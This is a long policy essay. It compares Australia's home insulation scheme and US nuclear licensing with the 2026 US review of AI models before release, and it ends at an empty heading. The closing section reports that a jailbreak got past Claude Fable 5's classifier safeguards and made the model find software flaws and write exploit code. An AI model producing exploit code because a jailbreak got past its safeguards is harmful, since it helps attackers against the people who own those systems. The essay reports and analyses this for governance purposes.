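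In April 2009 state officials told the department that a programme this big would attract unskilled workers and lead to poor installation. The department's own risk assessment that month listed 18 high or extreme risks, and the department had identified fire as a danger before the main phase began. Its risk adviser, Minter Ellison, gave it a register that called for a delay, according to SBS's *Garrett's department given risk register*. The minister, Peter Garrett, said in February 2010 that he had only just read the register. ANAO found that in April 2009 the department had assured him its plan was good enough to manage the risks.

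There was also a warning about reflective foil insulation, which conducts electricity. If a metal staple goes through the foil and into a live cable, the whole sheet can become live. New Zealand had left foil out of a similar programme after three people died fitting it under their own floors in 2007, but Australia allowed it.

The department meant to rely on inspections after the work instead of strict checks before it. But most of the inspection programme didn't start until mid-August, six weeks after claims began to surge, and the department didn't have its planned number of staff until December.

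### Four deaths and a closure

The first installer died in October 2009, and three more deaths followed. Three of the men died from electric shocks and one from heat exhaustion, according to Climate Control News' *Insulation program represents a litany of failures*. Their names were Matthew Fuller, Rueben Barnes, Marcus Wilson and Mitchell Sweeney.

After the first death, the government tightened its rules several times while the work continued. It announced safety changes in November. In December it told every installer to meet a minimum standard of competence, but gave them until February to prove it. It suspended the use of foil insulation on 9 February 2010, according to a list of ministerial statements from the Parliament of Australia, and closed the whole scheme ten days later.

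By March, inspectors had checked 13,808 roofs and found problems in about 29% of them, ranging from untidy work to serious danger. The government then had to pay for safety checks on about 50,000 homes with foil and at least 150,000 others. Of the first 1,526 foil homes it checked under the new programme, 36% needed the foil removed. The estimated cost of all this was A$424 million, nearly 30% of the A$1.45 billion the government had spent on the main phase.

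The Australian insulation scheme insulated about 1.1 million homes and created an estimated 6,000 to 10,000 jobs, though many of those jobs ended when it closed. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) called it a costly programme for the outcomes it achieved.

### Did the scheme make fires more likely?

Climate Control News reports 224 house fires under the programme, but other published counts are much lower. Some of the programme's defenders have argued that fires were no more common per insulated home than before 2009, and that the total looked alarming only because so many homes were insulated.

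An industry that insulates fifteen times as many homes will have about fifteen times as many fires even if the quality of its work stays the same. On the count of 224 fires, there was one fire for roughly every 4,900 homes. To judge whether that was better or worse than normal, we would need reliable counts of earlier fires and of the homes insulated in those years, and both are hard to get from an industry that was largely unregulated. Later inspections also complicate the comparison, because they probably prevented some fires that bad work would have caused. By August 2010 inspectors had visited 44,300 homes with non-foil insulation, and workers had carried out 3,215 repairs.

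Even if the defenders are right that a typical ceiling did not become more dangerous, their argument doesn't apply to the installers. It also doesn't excuse the department for leaving most of the checking until later when it already knew about the fire risk.

### The Royal Commission and its critics

In 2014 a Royal Commission led by Ian Hanger, a senior lawyer, concluded that the four deaths were avoidable and that the government's rush had contributed to them, according to SBS's *Batts bureaucrats could face repercussions*. Hanger found seven significant failings, including the conflict between insulating homes well and spending money fast, and a department poorly equipped for so large a job. He wrote that "it is not possible to isolate one error or failure", according to *Royal Commission Says Home Insulation Program Was Poorly Planned And Poorly Implemented* (2014).

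The Conversation's *Insulation royal commission exposes fatal market flaws* focuses mainly on Hanger's criticism of the business model, in which start-ups took over work that the public service might have supervised. That explanation is only partly convincing, because private contractors also did most of the work in Britain. But the British boards had eight main contractors and could check their work, while the Australian department had thousands of firms, many only months old.

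The states' responsibility is more disputed. Hanger thought the federal government was misguided to expect them to enforce their own workplace safety laws. Brennan (2014), in *The Royal Commission into the Home Insulation Program*, objects that safety, training and building rules were the states' job and that Hanger's report excused them. But only South Australia licensed insulation installers, according to Crikey, an Australian news site. The federal department, which paid for a million installations, could have checked this before relying on the other states.

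Politics also affected how people read the report. Tony Abbott's government, which received it, had attacked the scheme for years. Austin, in *Hanger's HIP royal commission*, calls the inquiry politically motivated and criticises it for not examining how far the scheme had met its aims. That is a fair criticism of the report's scope, but it doesn't undermine the safety findings, since ANAO had criticised the same weak controls four years earlier.

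### Pace, and the power to slow down

The two programmes had similar fault rates, though the figures measure different things. Around one British conversion in five needed further attention in early 1970, and Australian inspectors found faults in 29% of the roofs they inspected. Installers in both countries clearly made a lot of mistakes. People in Britain found out quickly, because a cooker that won't light is obvious and a repair team was nearby. Australian householders couldn't see badly fitted foil from their living rooms, and inspectors had checked only about one roof in 80 by March 2010.

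The table gives the average number of homes a week. British years run from April to March, and the Australian figures count rebates.

| Programme | Period | Homes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1967–68 | 800 |
| Britain | 1968–69 | 7,700 |
| Britain | 1969–70 | 20,200 |
| Britain | 1970–71 | 37,900 |
| Britain | 1971–72 (peak) | 44,700 |
| Australia | February–June 2009 | 3,500 |
| Australia | July 2009–February 2010 | 35,000 |

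The Australian scheme took months to reach a pace that Britain reached only in the third year of its main programme. Some of that extra speed was reasonable, because insulating a ceiling is simpler than altering three appliances. But Britain spent those years training workers, and the Australian scheme grew faster than anyone could have trained its installers.

Converting one district at a time also let the British boards learn as they went. North Thames left central London until 1973, after it had made its mistakes in easier places. In Australia, installers worked wherever householders and salesmen agreed on a job, so the same mistake could happen all over the country in the same week.

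The British boards were also clearly responsible for what happened. A board surveyed the homes, hired the contractors and dealt with complaints, and dissatisfied customers could go to a consultative council. In Australia, the environment department wrote the rules, the health insurance claims agency (Medicare Australia) paid the installers, and the states were supposed to deal with safety and consumer disputes. The department gave state consumer agencies no extra resources for this.

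A staged rollout with a pause, like releasing an AI model to a small group of users first, requires work that can be divided, so that one part can stop while the rest continues. Someone also has to count faults, and the person who sees the count has to be able to stop the work. North Thames met these conditions in 1969. It didn't need the minister's permission to pause, and it could wait without losing customers.

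The power to pause was still limited in Britain. Lever refused to stop the national programme in 1970, weeks after another minister had told Parliament that there were no plans even to slow it (Hansard, 1970). If the fault had been in natural gas itself rather than in the fitting, a regional pause would not have been enough.

The Australian government had the power to stop work, and did so in February 2010, but the decision was hard because a pause would have defeated the purpose of a stimulus and left thousands of new firms without income. The eventual stop covered the whole scheme, and many manufacturers and installers got into financial difficulty. Suspending only foil insulation after the first death would have been a far smaller step. New Zealand's programme and an earlier one in the state of Victoria had safeguards from early on, including compulsory training, a list of approved products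 and proper inspections. ANAO thought the Australian scheme could have benefited from copying them. Both programmes differed from it in scale and speed, however, so they don't prove that anyone could have insulated a million homes safely in a year.

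## Civil nuclear power: one agency as promoter and licensor

The British gas boards ran the conversion programme and also answered for its safety. Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a similar pair of jobs for nuclear power. From 1954 until January 1975, the AEC had to persuade private companies to build reactors and decide whether each reactor was safe enough to run. Its main tool was the licence, which steamboat inspectors had used a century earlier.

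### The end of the government monopoly

A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a generator. The US government first developed the technology for bombs. In 1946 Congress gave the new five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) almost complete control of the technology and barred private firms from using it commercially.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened up the technical data on nuclear power and let private firms own reactors under licence. Congress passed it mostly because of the Cold War, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), which the present regulator published. Nobody expected a power shortage soon, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build working reactors first. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) now had to make weapons, encourage nuclear power and protect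 the public from its hazards.

In January 1955 the AEC offered to help companies build demonstration reactors. It would do research in its own laboratories, pay a fixed sum towards the companies' research, and lend them fuel free for seven years. The companies had to pay for construction and the other running costs. By August, five companies or groups had announced plants, two of them without asking for help.

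Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, thought this was too slow. In 1956 two of them introduced a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself, and Congress narrowly rejected it. The AEC's leaders wanted private industry to build the plants, so they badly needed private reactors to cite as progress.

### What an applicant had to show

A company needed one permission to build a reactor and another to run it. To get the construction permit, it described the site, the building specifications, the safety features and how it planned to operate the plant. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed the application before the commissioners decided.

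At this stage, the company had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at that site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public", but it did not need a finished design. After building the plant, the company had to satisfy the AEC that it fully met the safety requirements before loading fuel.

Boiler inspectors could test a boiler by raising the pressure to see whether the iron held. The AEC had no comparable test for reactors, and their designs varied too much for one set of rules, so it judged each case separately. The chairman of its advisory committee told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

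AEC officials knew it was debatable to let construction start before they had answered every safety question, but they saw no other way to develop the technology quickly. By the time they decided whether to grant an operating license, the company had spent most of the money for the plant, so a refusal would be very expensive.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, later called Fermi 1, was a fast breeder, which makes new fuel as it runs. Engineers knew much less about this type than about reactors cooled by ordinary water. The advisory committee told the AEC privately that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there "without public hazard".

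That June a congressman accused the industry of not really intending to build the reactor. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, replied that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he would be there. The AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the advisers' doubts. When the Joint Committee asked for the advisers' report, the AEC offered it only on condition that the committee keep it confidential. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy.

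The AEC granted the permit on 2 August by three votes to one, with Murray against. Its staff had supported the application because the company promised to run tests that would answer the advisers' questions. The commissioners added the word "conditional" to the permit. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a non-profit group, says Strauss attended the ceremony while the application was still under review, but Walker and Wellock's dates put the permit six days before the ceremony.

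Fermi 1 ran at low power for several years. After it reached full power, a fault in the flow of its sodium coolant melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a report from a group that supports new energy technology. No radiation escaped. The advisers had been right that the design could still behave unexpectedly, though the accident didn't endanger Detroit.

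Congress responded in 1957 by making the advisory committee permanent by law, requiring the AEC to publish the committee's reports on licence applications, and requiring a public hearing on every reactor application. The Joint Committee's staff considered moving regulation to a separate agency but advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to find enough qualified people who wanted only to regulate.

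### Who would pay for an accident

The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because they were attached to a bill it wanted, which would provide government insurance for reactor accidents. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other industry, but a bad accident could cost far more. General Electric told Congress that without government insurance it would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois, and the utility building Indian Point, near New York City, said it would not load fuel.

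Under the Price-Anderson Act of August 1957, the government added $500 million in cover for each reactor. Victims of an accident could claim up to $560 million in total, unless Congress voted more. Nobody could reliably estimate the damage an accident would cause, so Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million rather arbitrarily, to avoid making an unlimited commitment to the industry.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, taxpayers carried about 89% of the insured risk. Reactor insurers therefore had less reason to inspect than boiler insurers, who paid the whole loss, so safety depended more on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Act guaranteed money for victims, but Walker and Wellock conclude that its main purpose was to promote nuclear power.

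### Orders outrun the regulators

In 1963 General Electric underbid the makers of coal plants by agreeing to build a complete 515-megawatt nuclear plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, or about $128 per kilowatt. It expected to lose money on the deal but hoped to win over other buyers. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped selling plants this way, but utilities rushed to order reactors.

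| Year | Reactors ordered | Share of all new generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

Manufacturers also designed much bigger plants. Many new orders were for 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although the industry had only run reactors of about 200 megawatts or less.

Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600% while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%, so the workload per person more than quadrupled. Walker and Wellock report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year in 1965 to over 18 months by 1970. Longstreth and colleagues give a steeper rise, from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970.

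### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the fuel is still decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, that heat can melt the fuel. The AEC had relied on the containment building, a strong shell around the reactor, to hold in any radiation, but in 1967 an AEC task force found that melted fuel might break through the shell. Public safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which floods the reactor with water, and engineers had very little experimental evidence of how well it worked.

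The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but the project kept falling behind, partly because the AEC moved money from safety research to its favourite project, the fast breeder reactor.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests of emergency cooling on an electrically heated model of a reactor core. The model was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a core in a power station. The researchers let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water's path, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

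The model was very different from a real reactor, so the tests didn't prove that real systems would fail. But the result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the AEC's methods for predicting what would happen in an accident. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and withheld them even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect limited the heat a reactor could produce, so some plants would have to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the rules vague and meaningless, and some scientists in the AEC's laboratories shared its doubts.

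The AEC then held one public hearing to settle the question for all reactors, so that opponents wouldn't raise it in every licence case. The hearing began in early 1972, lasted 135 days spread over a year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. AEC experts publicly disagreed with one another, often making front-page news.

The final rule made small but important changes to the interim one. The hearing probably hurt the AEC's reputation more than it changed its rules, largely because people now knew that the agency had hidden the tests.

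### The split and Three Mile Island

By then critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. In October 1971 its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry leaders that the agency would no longer fight their political and commercial battles and would act mainly as a referee. But the final push to split the agency came after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, when President Nixon asked Congress for a new energy agency, partly to speed up reactor licensing.

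President Ford signed the law dividing the AEC on 11 October 1974, and the two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2025). The NRC took over licensing and safety. The other agency took over research and promotion, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The control panel didn't show this clearly. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators cut its flow to a trickle, and about half of the core melted. The containment held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped. About 144,000 people left the area. Two decades of health studies found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

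The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It also:

- stationed at least two inspectors at every plant
- tightened the training and testing of operators
- opened an office to study reports of faults from all plants
- required plans for evacuating people within ten miles

The last rule let state governments obstruct a plant, because the NRC couldn't force them to take part in planning or drills. New York refused to join either for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The NRC also issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

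### Did promotion weaken safety?

The best evidence that promoting nuclear power influenced how the AEC regulated it comes from the agency's own decisions. Vance gave the programme's schedule as a reason to permit Fermi 1, and the AEC cut the research that would have tested emergency cooling. After Three Mile Island, a commission of experts set up by President Carter found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in key offices of the NRC, which had taken over licensing from the AEC.

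It is much harder to show that promotion caused an accident. Three Mile Island happened four years after the AEC was split. The emergency cooling system, which had worried the AEC's critics most, worked until the operators turned it down. Regulators had concentrated on breaks in large pipes and paid too little attention to small faults and operator training, a mistake that an agency with no promotional duties could also make. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed them on. The AEC's regulatory staff had demanded backup equipment and cautious assumptions over the industry's protests.

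The damage to public trust is clearer. The AEC read a new environmental law narrowly, partly to avoid delay. In 1971 a federal court ruled that this reading made "a mockery of the Act". Longstreth and colleagues estimate that the ruling added about two years to every licensing decision then under way.

### Did licensing make reactors too slow and too expensive?

The second reactor at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania took more than twice as long as the first to get from construction permit to operating licence. The first took six years, starting in June 1970. The second took more than thirteen, from May 1974 to August 1987.

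Slower construction makes a reactor more expensive even if nothing else changes. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion at 8% interest, in equal yearly amounts, to build one. After six years it owes about $1.22 billion. If it spreads the same borrowing over thirteen years, it owes about $1.65 billion, or 35% more. New safety requirements that force builders to redo finished work add to the cost.

But licensing was only one cause of delay. Permits took longer partly because the AEC had too few staff for the number and size of the applications, and it could have shortened the wait by hiring more people, without dropping any safety rule. Orders had also slowed before Three Mile Island, and after 1978 utilities ordered no new reactors until the 2000s. Oyster Creek's $128 per kilowatt is a misleading baseline for measuring the rise in costs, because General Electric sold the plant at a loss.

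Plant operators complained that regulators wasted their time. In a 1994 study that the utilities paid for, 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for not doing what it asked. But in 1997, congressional auditors criticized the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants. In 2000 the NRC adopted a new system that ranked problems by their importance for safety, and both the industry and a prominent critic praised it. American reactors produced just over 60% of their potential output in the 1980s and had begun to exceed 90% by 2000. Most of that improvement came before the new system, so the reform can't have caused it.

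The 2000s also suggest that licensing was not the only obstacle to new reactors. Congress offered loan guarantees and tax incentives, and the NRC hired about a third more staff. By 2010, the NRC offered a single licence for construction and operation, and utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. Most of the projects still collapsed, which Longstreth and colleagues blame on cheap shale gas, the recession, a shortage of skilled workers, and new security and regulatory costs. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, but at a high cost.

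### Did state control hold the technology back?

One opinion piece, summarised by the technology news site OODA Loop, blames state control itself and uses the AEC as a warning against nationalising AI infrastructure. It argues that the AEC put weapons ahead of electricity, which could otherwise have become almost free over time.

The first half of this argument is sound for 1946 to 1954. Private firms could not build reactors or see much of the technical data, and in 1953 industry spokesmen told Congress that these restrictions prevented progress. The AEC later favored the breeder, and also took money for it from research on the reactors that utilities were buying.

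The second half is weak. When Congress opened the industry in 1954, private firms held back because reactors were expensive and risky, and they wanted government insurance before going ahead. The idea of almost free electricity resembles Strauss's 1954 remark that nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter", which Walker and Wellock call a flight of fancy. The foreign programmes that worried Congress belonged to the Soviet Union and to Britain, where the state owned the electricity industry.

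### New orders for the regulator since 2025

In 2024 Congress told the NRC not to limit the safe use of nuclear energy unnecessarily. The NRC's mission statement now includes "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. President Trump went further in May 2025. In Executive Order 14300, he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and called for fixed deadlines on licensing decisions and a complete revision of the NRC's rules within 18 months. The administration also fired one of the commissioners.

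The 18 months ended in November 2026 with the work unfinished. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had said in September that it would continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The largest proposal, a 553-page rewrite of the licensing rules, came out in July. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) calls it possibly the most consequential in a generation. The table shows the status of the work in early December 2026.

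| Change | State |
|---|---|
| Licensing route for new reactor types, which Congress ordered in 2019 | Final, March 2026 |
| Use of evidence from military and Energy Department test reactors | Final, October 2026 |
| Deadlines for contested hearings | Final, October 2026 |
| Narrower role for the advisory committee | Issued in November, comments open until 17 December |
| Rewrite of licensing, oversight and siting rules | Proposed, July 2026 |
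| Narrower environmental reviews and a changed radiation rule | Proposed |

A company that relies on a government test reactor must still show that it meets the NRC's requirements and identify every difference that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Contested hearings will start while staff are still reviewing an application, and most should finish in about a year (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The hearing rule doesn't change the standards for a licence, but the NRC has separately proposed changing a radiation protection rule.

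The advisory committee that doubted Fermi 1 will now concentrate on important safety issues and "truly novel or noteworthy" reactors, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). It will no longer have to review every renewal of an existing plant's licence. Gayed's investor newsletter, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026), counts 85 affected renewals. A first-of-a-kind design like Fermi 1 should still go to the committee. Longstreth and colleagues support this narrower focus, but they warn that too much change at once could slow licensing and cause nuclear power to lose public support.

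The dispute over the regulator's independence is more serious. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says the 2025 orders compromised that independence, partly because the NRC must now submit rule changes to the White House for approval. Nieh denies this and says the NRC makes its own decisions. The NRC aims to approve new reactors within 18 months, but Nieh says it will take longer if safety requires it. A good test would be a politically important reactor whose safety questions take more than 18 months to answer. Vance faced roughly that situation with Fermi 1.

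### What researchers take from nuclear history for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* sorts its 43 works into four groups, on the early years of a new technology, international security, international agreements and domestic safety regulation. The domestic group is the newest and the most optimistic. Its members treat the NRC as a possible model for an AI regulator, and their proposals include:

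- a single outside body with its own technical experts, which would watch AI systems from development through to use
- "affirmative safety", which means that developers must show in advance that risks stay below a set limit
- rules for reporting accidents and near misses
- liability law like that for reactors, which puts responsibility on the operator and combines limits, insurance and sometimes government cover

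These proposals leave out some of the AEC's difficulties. Congress's advisers doubted in the 1950s that a separate regulator could find enough qualified staff, and AI companies now compete hard for the experts an AI regulator would need. Affirmative safety also requires measuring risk, which nuclear engineers struggled to do for decades. In 1972 the AEC commissioned a study that tried to calculate the odds of a serious accident. The NRC published it in 1975 but withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

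The review finds that researchers use the nuclear comparison in three main ways. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence. They use it to avoid repeating failed plans, such as the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They also use it to make bold ideas easier to discuss, because governments once took equally bold ones seriously.

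Many of the 43 works also list differences between AI and nuclear technology: software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and AI changes faster than institutions can respond. The review included only works that draw on nuclear history and make recommendations about AI, so people who think the comparison is useless were less likely to appear in it. The review is therefore better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of whether nuclear-style rules would work.

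According to Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology and limit the spread of weapons, but he also wanted to make nuclear development look legitimate despite its risks. The controls that followed were the ones governments would accept, which were not always the most secure.

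## The United States review of AI models before release

Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission its licensing power by statute, but no federal statute requires an AI company to get permission before releasing a model. The executive order behind the American review of new models disclaims any such requirement. Still, in June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its strongest public model offline for 19 days, and a White House request held back OpenAI's for 13 days.

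### From voluntary tests to Claude Mythos

The Commerce Department had been testing AI companies' models for nearly two years by then. In 2024 its AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements*. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a move away from regulation, but the work stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware. CAISI tests whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon.

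In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, so it voluntarily limited access to a few organisations, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The episode alarmed the White House, which had until then opposed almost any brake on AI development. By early May, officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for more oversight, and some wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

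On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older agreements, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. But its new director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, had recently lost the job after four days.

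President Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May, with technology executives as guests, but called it off hours before. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other people in the industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have let the government see a powerful model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with anyone else. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

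The loudest objection to the draft was that it would slow American companies in their race with China. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, thinks the worry that a voluntary review could become a licence in practice explains more about the final text. Twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a version that cut the 90 days to 30.

### What the order set up

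Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the full text of Executive Order 14409 of 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the review. The NSA is the American agency for electronic spying and code-breaking. CISA helps to protect civilian computer systems. The review works like this:

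1. The agencies write a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how good a model is at hacking, and choose the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model is covered, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
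4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to give organisations such as power companies and banks a head start in fixing their systems.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. Under the last clause of Section 3, officials can't use the section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though many news reports described them as a wait before public release. A developer that gave the government a model on 1 September could share it with partners on 1 October and with the public some time after that. The order sets no limit on the partner stage.

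The benchmark also tests only hacking. A model that could help design a dangerous virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not count as covered, though CAISI might still test it under its own agreements.

The order also moved the main decision away from CAISI. The NSA's director makes the designation, though the lead agencies consult CAISI's parent agency, NIST, among others, on the benchmark. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before, according to Gizmodo.

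The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It told CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A company that joins the review therefore gets a say in who receives its model early, and some of those organisations may become customers.

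### Fable 5 goes offline

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The agencies had not yet designed the review, but in the weeks before the release, the American government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards.

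On Friday 12 June at 5.21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

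The letter didn't describe the danger in detail. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The researchers had used it to make Fable 5 find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this gave an attacker nothing new. Three less capable models found the same flaws. All eight other models Anthropic tested could write the same attack code, including its own small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. If that is right, switching off Fable 5 did little to keep the ability away from hackers.

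Anthropic also explained why a jailbreak can succeed without doing much harm. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, such as routine work on fixing a company's own code. A jailbreak that unlocks only these requests gives the user help that Anthropic would have considered safe anyway. The serious kind, which Anthropic calls universal, unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and nobody had reported one for Fable 5.

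This account comes from Anthropic, which was losing money every day its model stayed offline. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. But the government published neither its evidence nor its reasoning, so only Anthropic's side is public in any detail.

There was also no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is, so an official had to decide on a Friday afternoon, without a standard scale, whether a successful bypass was an emergency. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on added ability.

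On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more ordinary coding requests.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, supply computing power for the tests and report serious jailbreaks quickly. It described these promises as partly a continuation of earlier work and did not say whether Lutnick had required them. Still, the company ended the month with more obligations than it had at the start, although Congress had passed no law.

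### Is answering a prompt an export?

Under export law, the Commerce Department can notify a single company by confidential letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

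Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes both uses as new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its weights or source code. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer never receives the technology or the source code. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power.

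*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, examines what Anthropic might have exported. People who use Fable 5 type requests and get answers, but they never see the model's weights, design or code. The department said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology alone doesn't count as receiving it.

The department's best reply concerns distillation, which means training a copy of a model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. But the export rules already cover a similar case. Giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as a controlled release, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the original code from it.

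Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the department some basis for fearing foreign spies, but finds no precedent for extending a provision about a few countries' military intelligence to all foreigners worldwide. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which left a court with much less reason to settle the question.

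Members of Congress also had doubts, and in a letter of 18 June they asked what the action meant for the rest of the AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. One department had therefore shut off a product with millions of users through a process with fewer checks than the review Trump had announced ten days earlier.

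### GPT-5.6 waits for a green light

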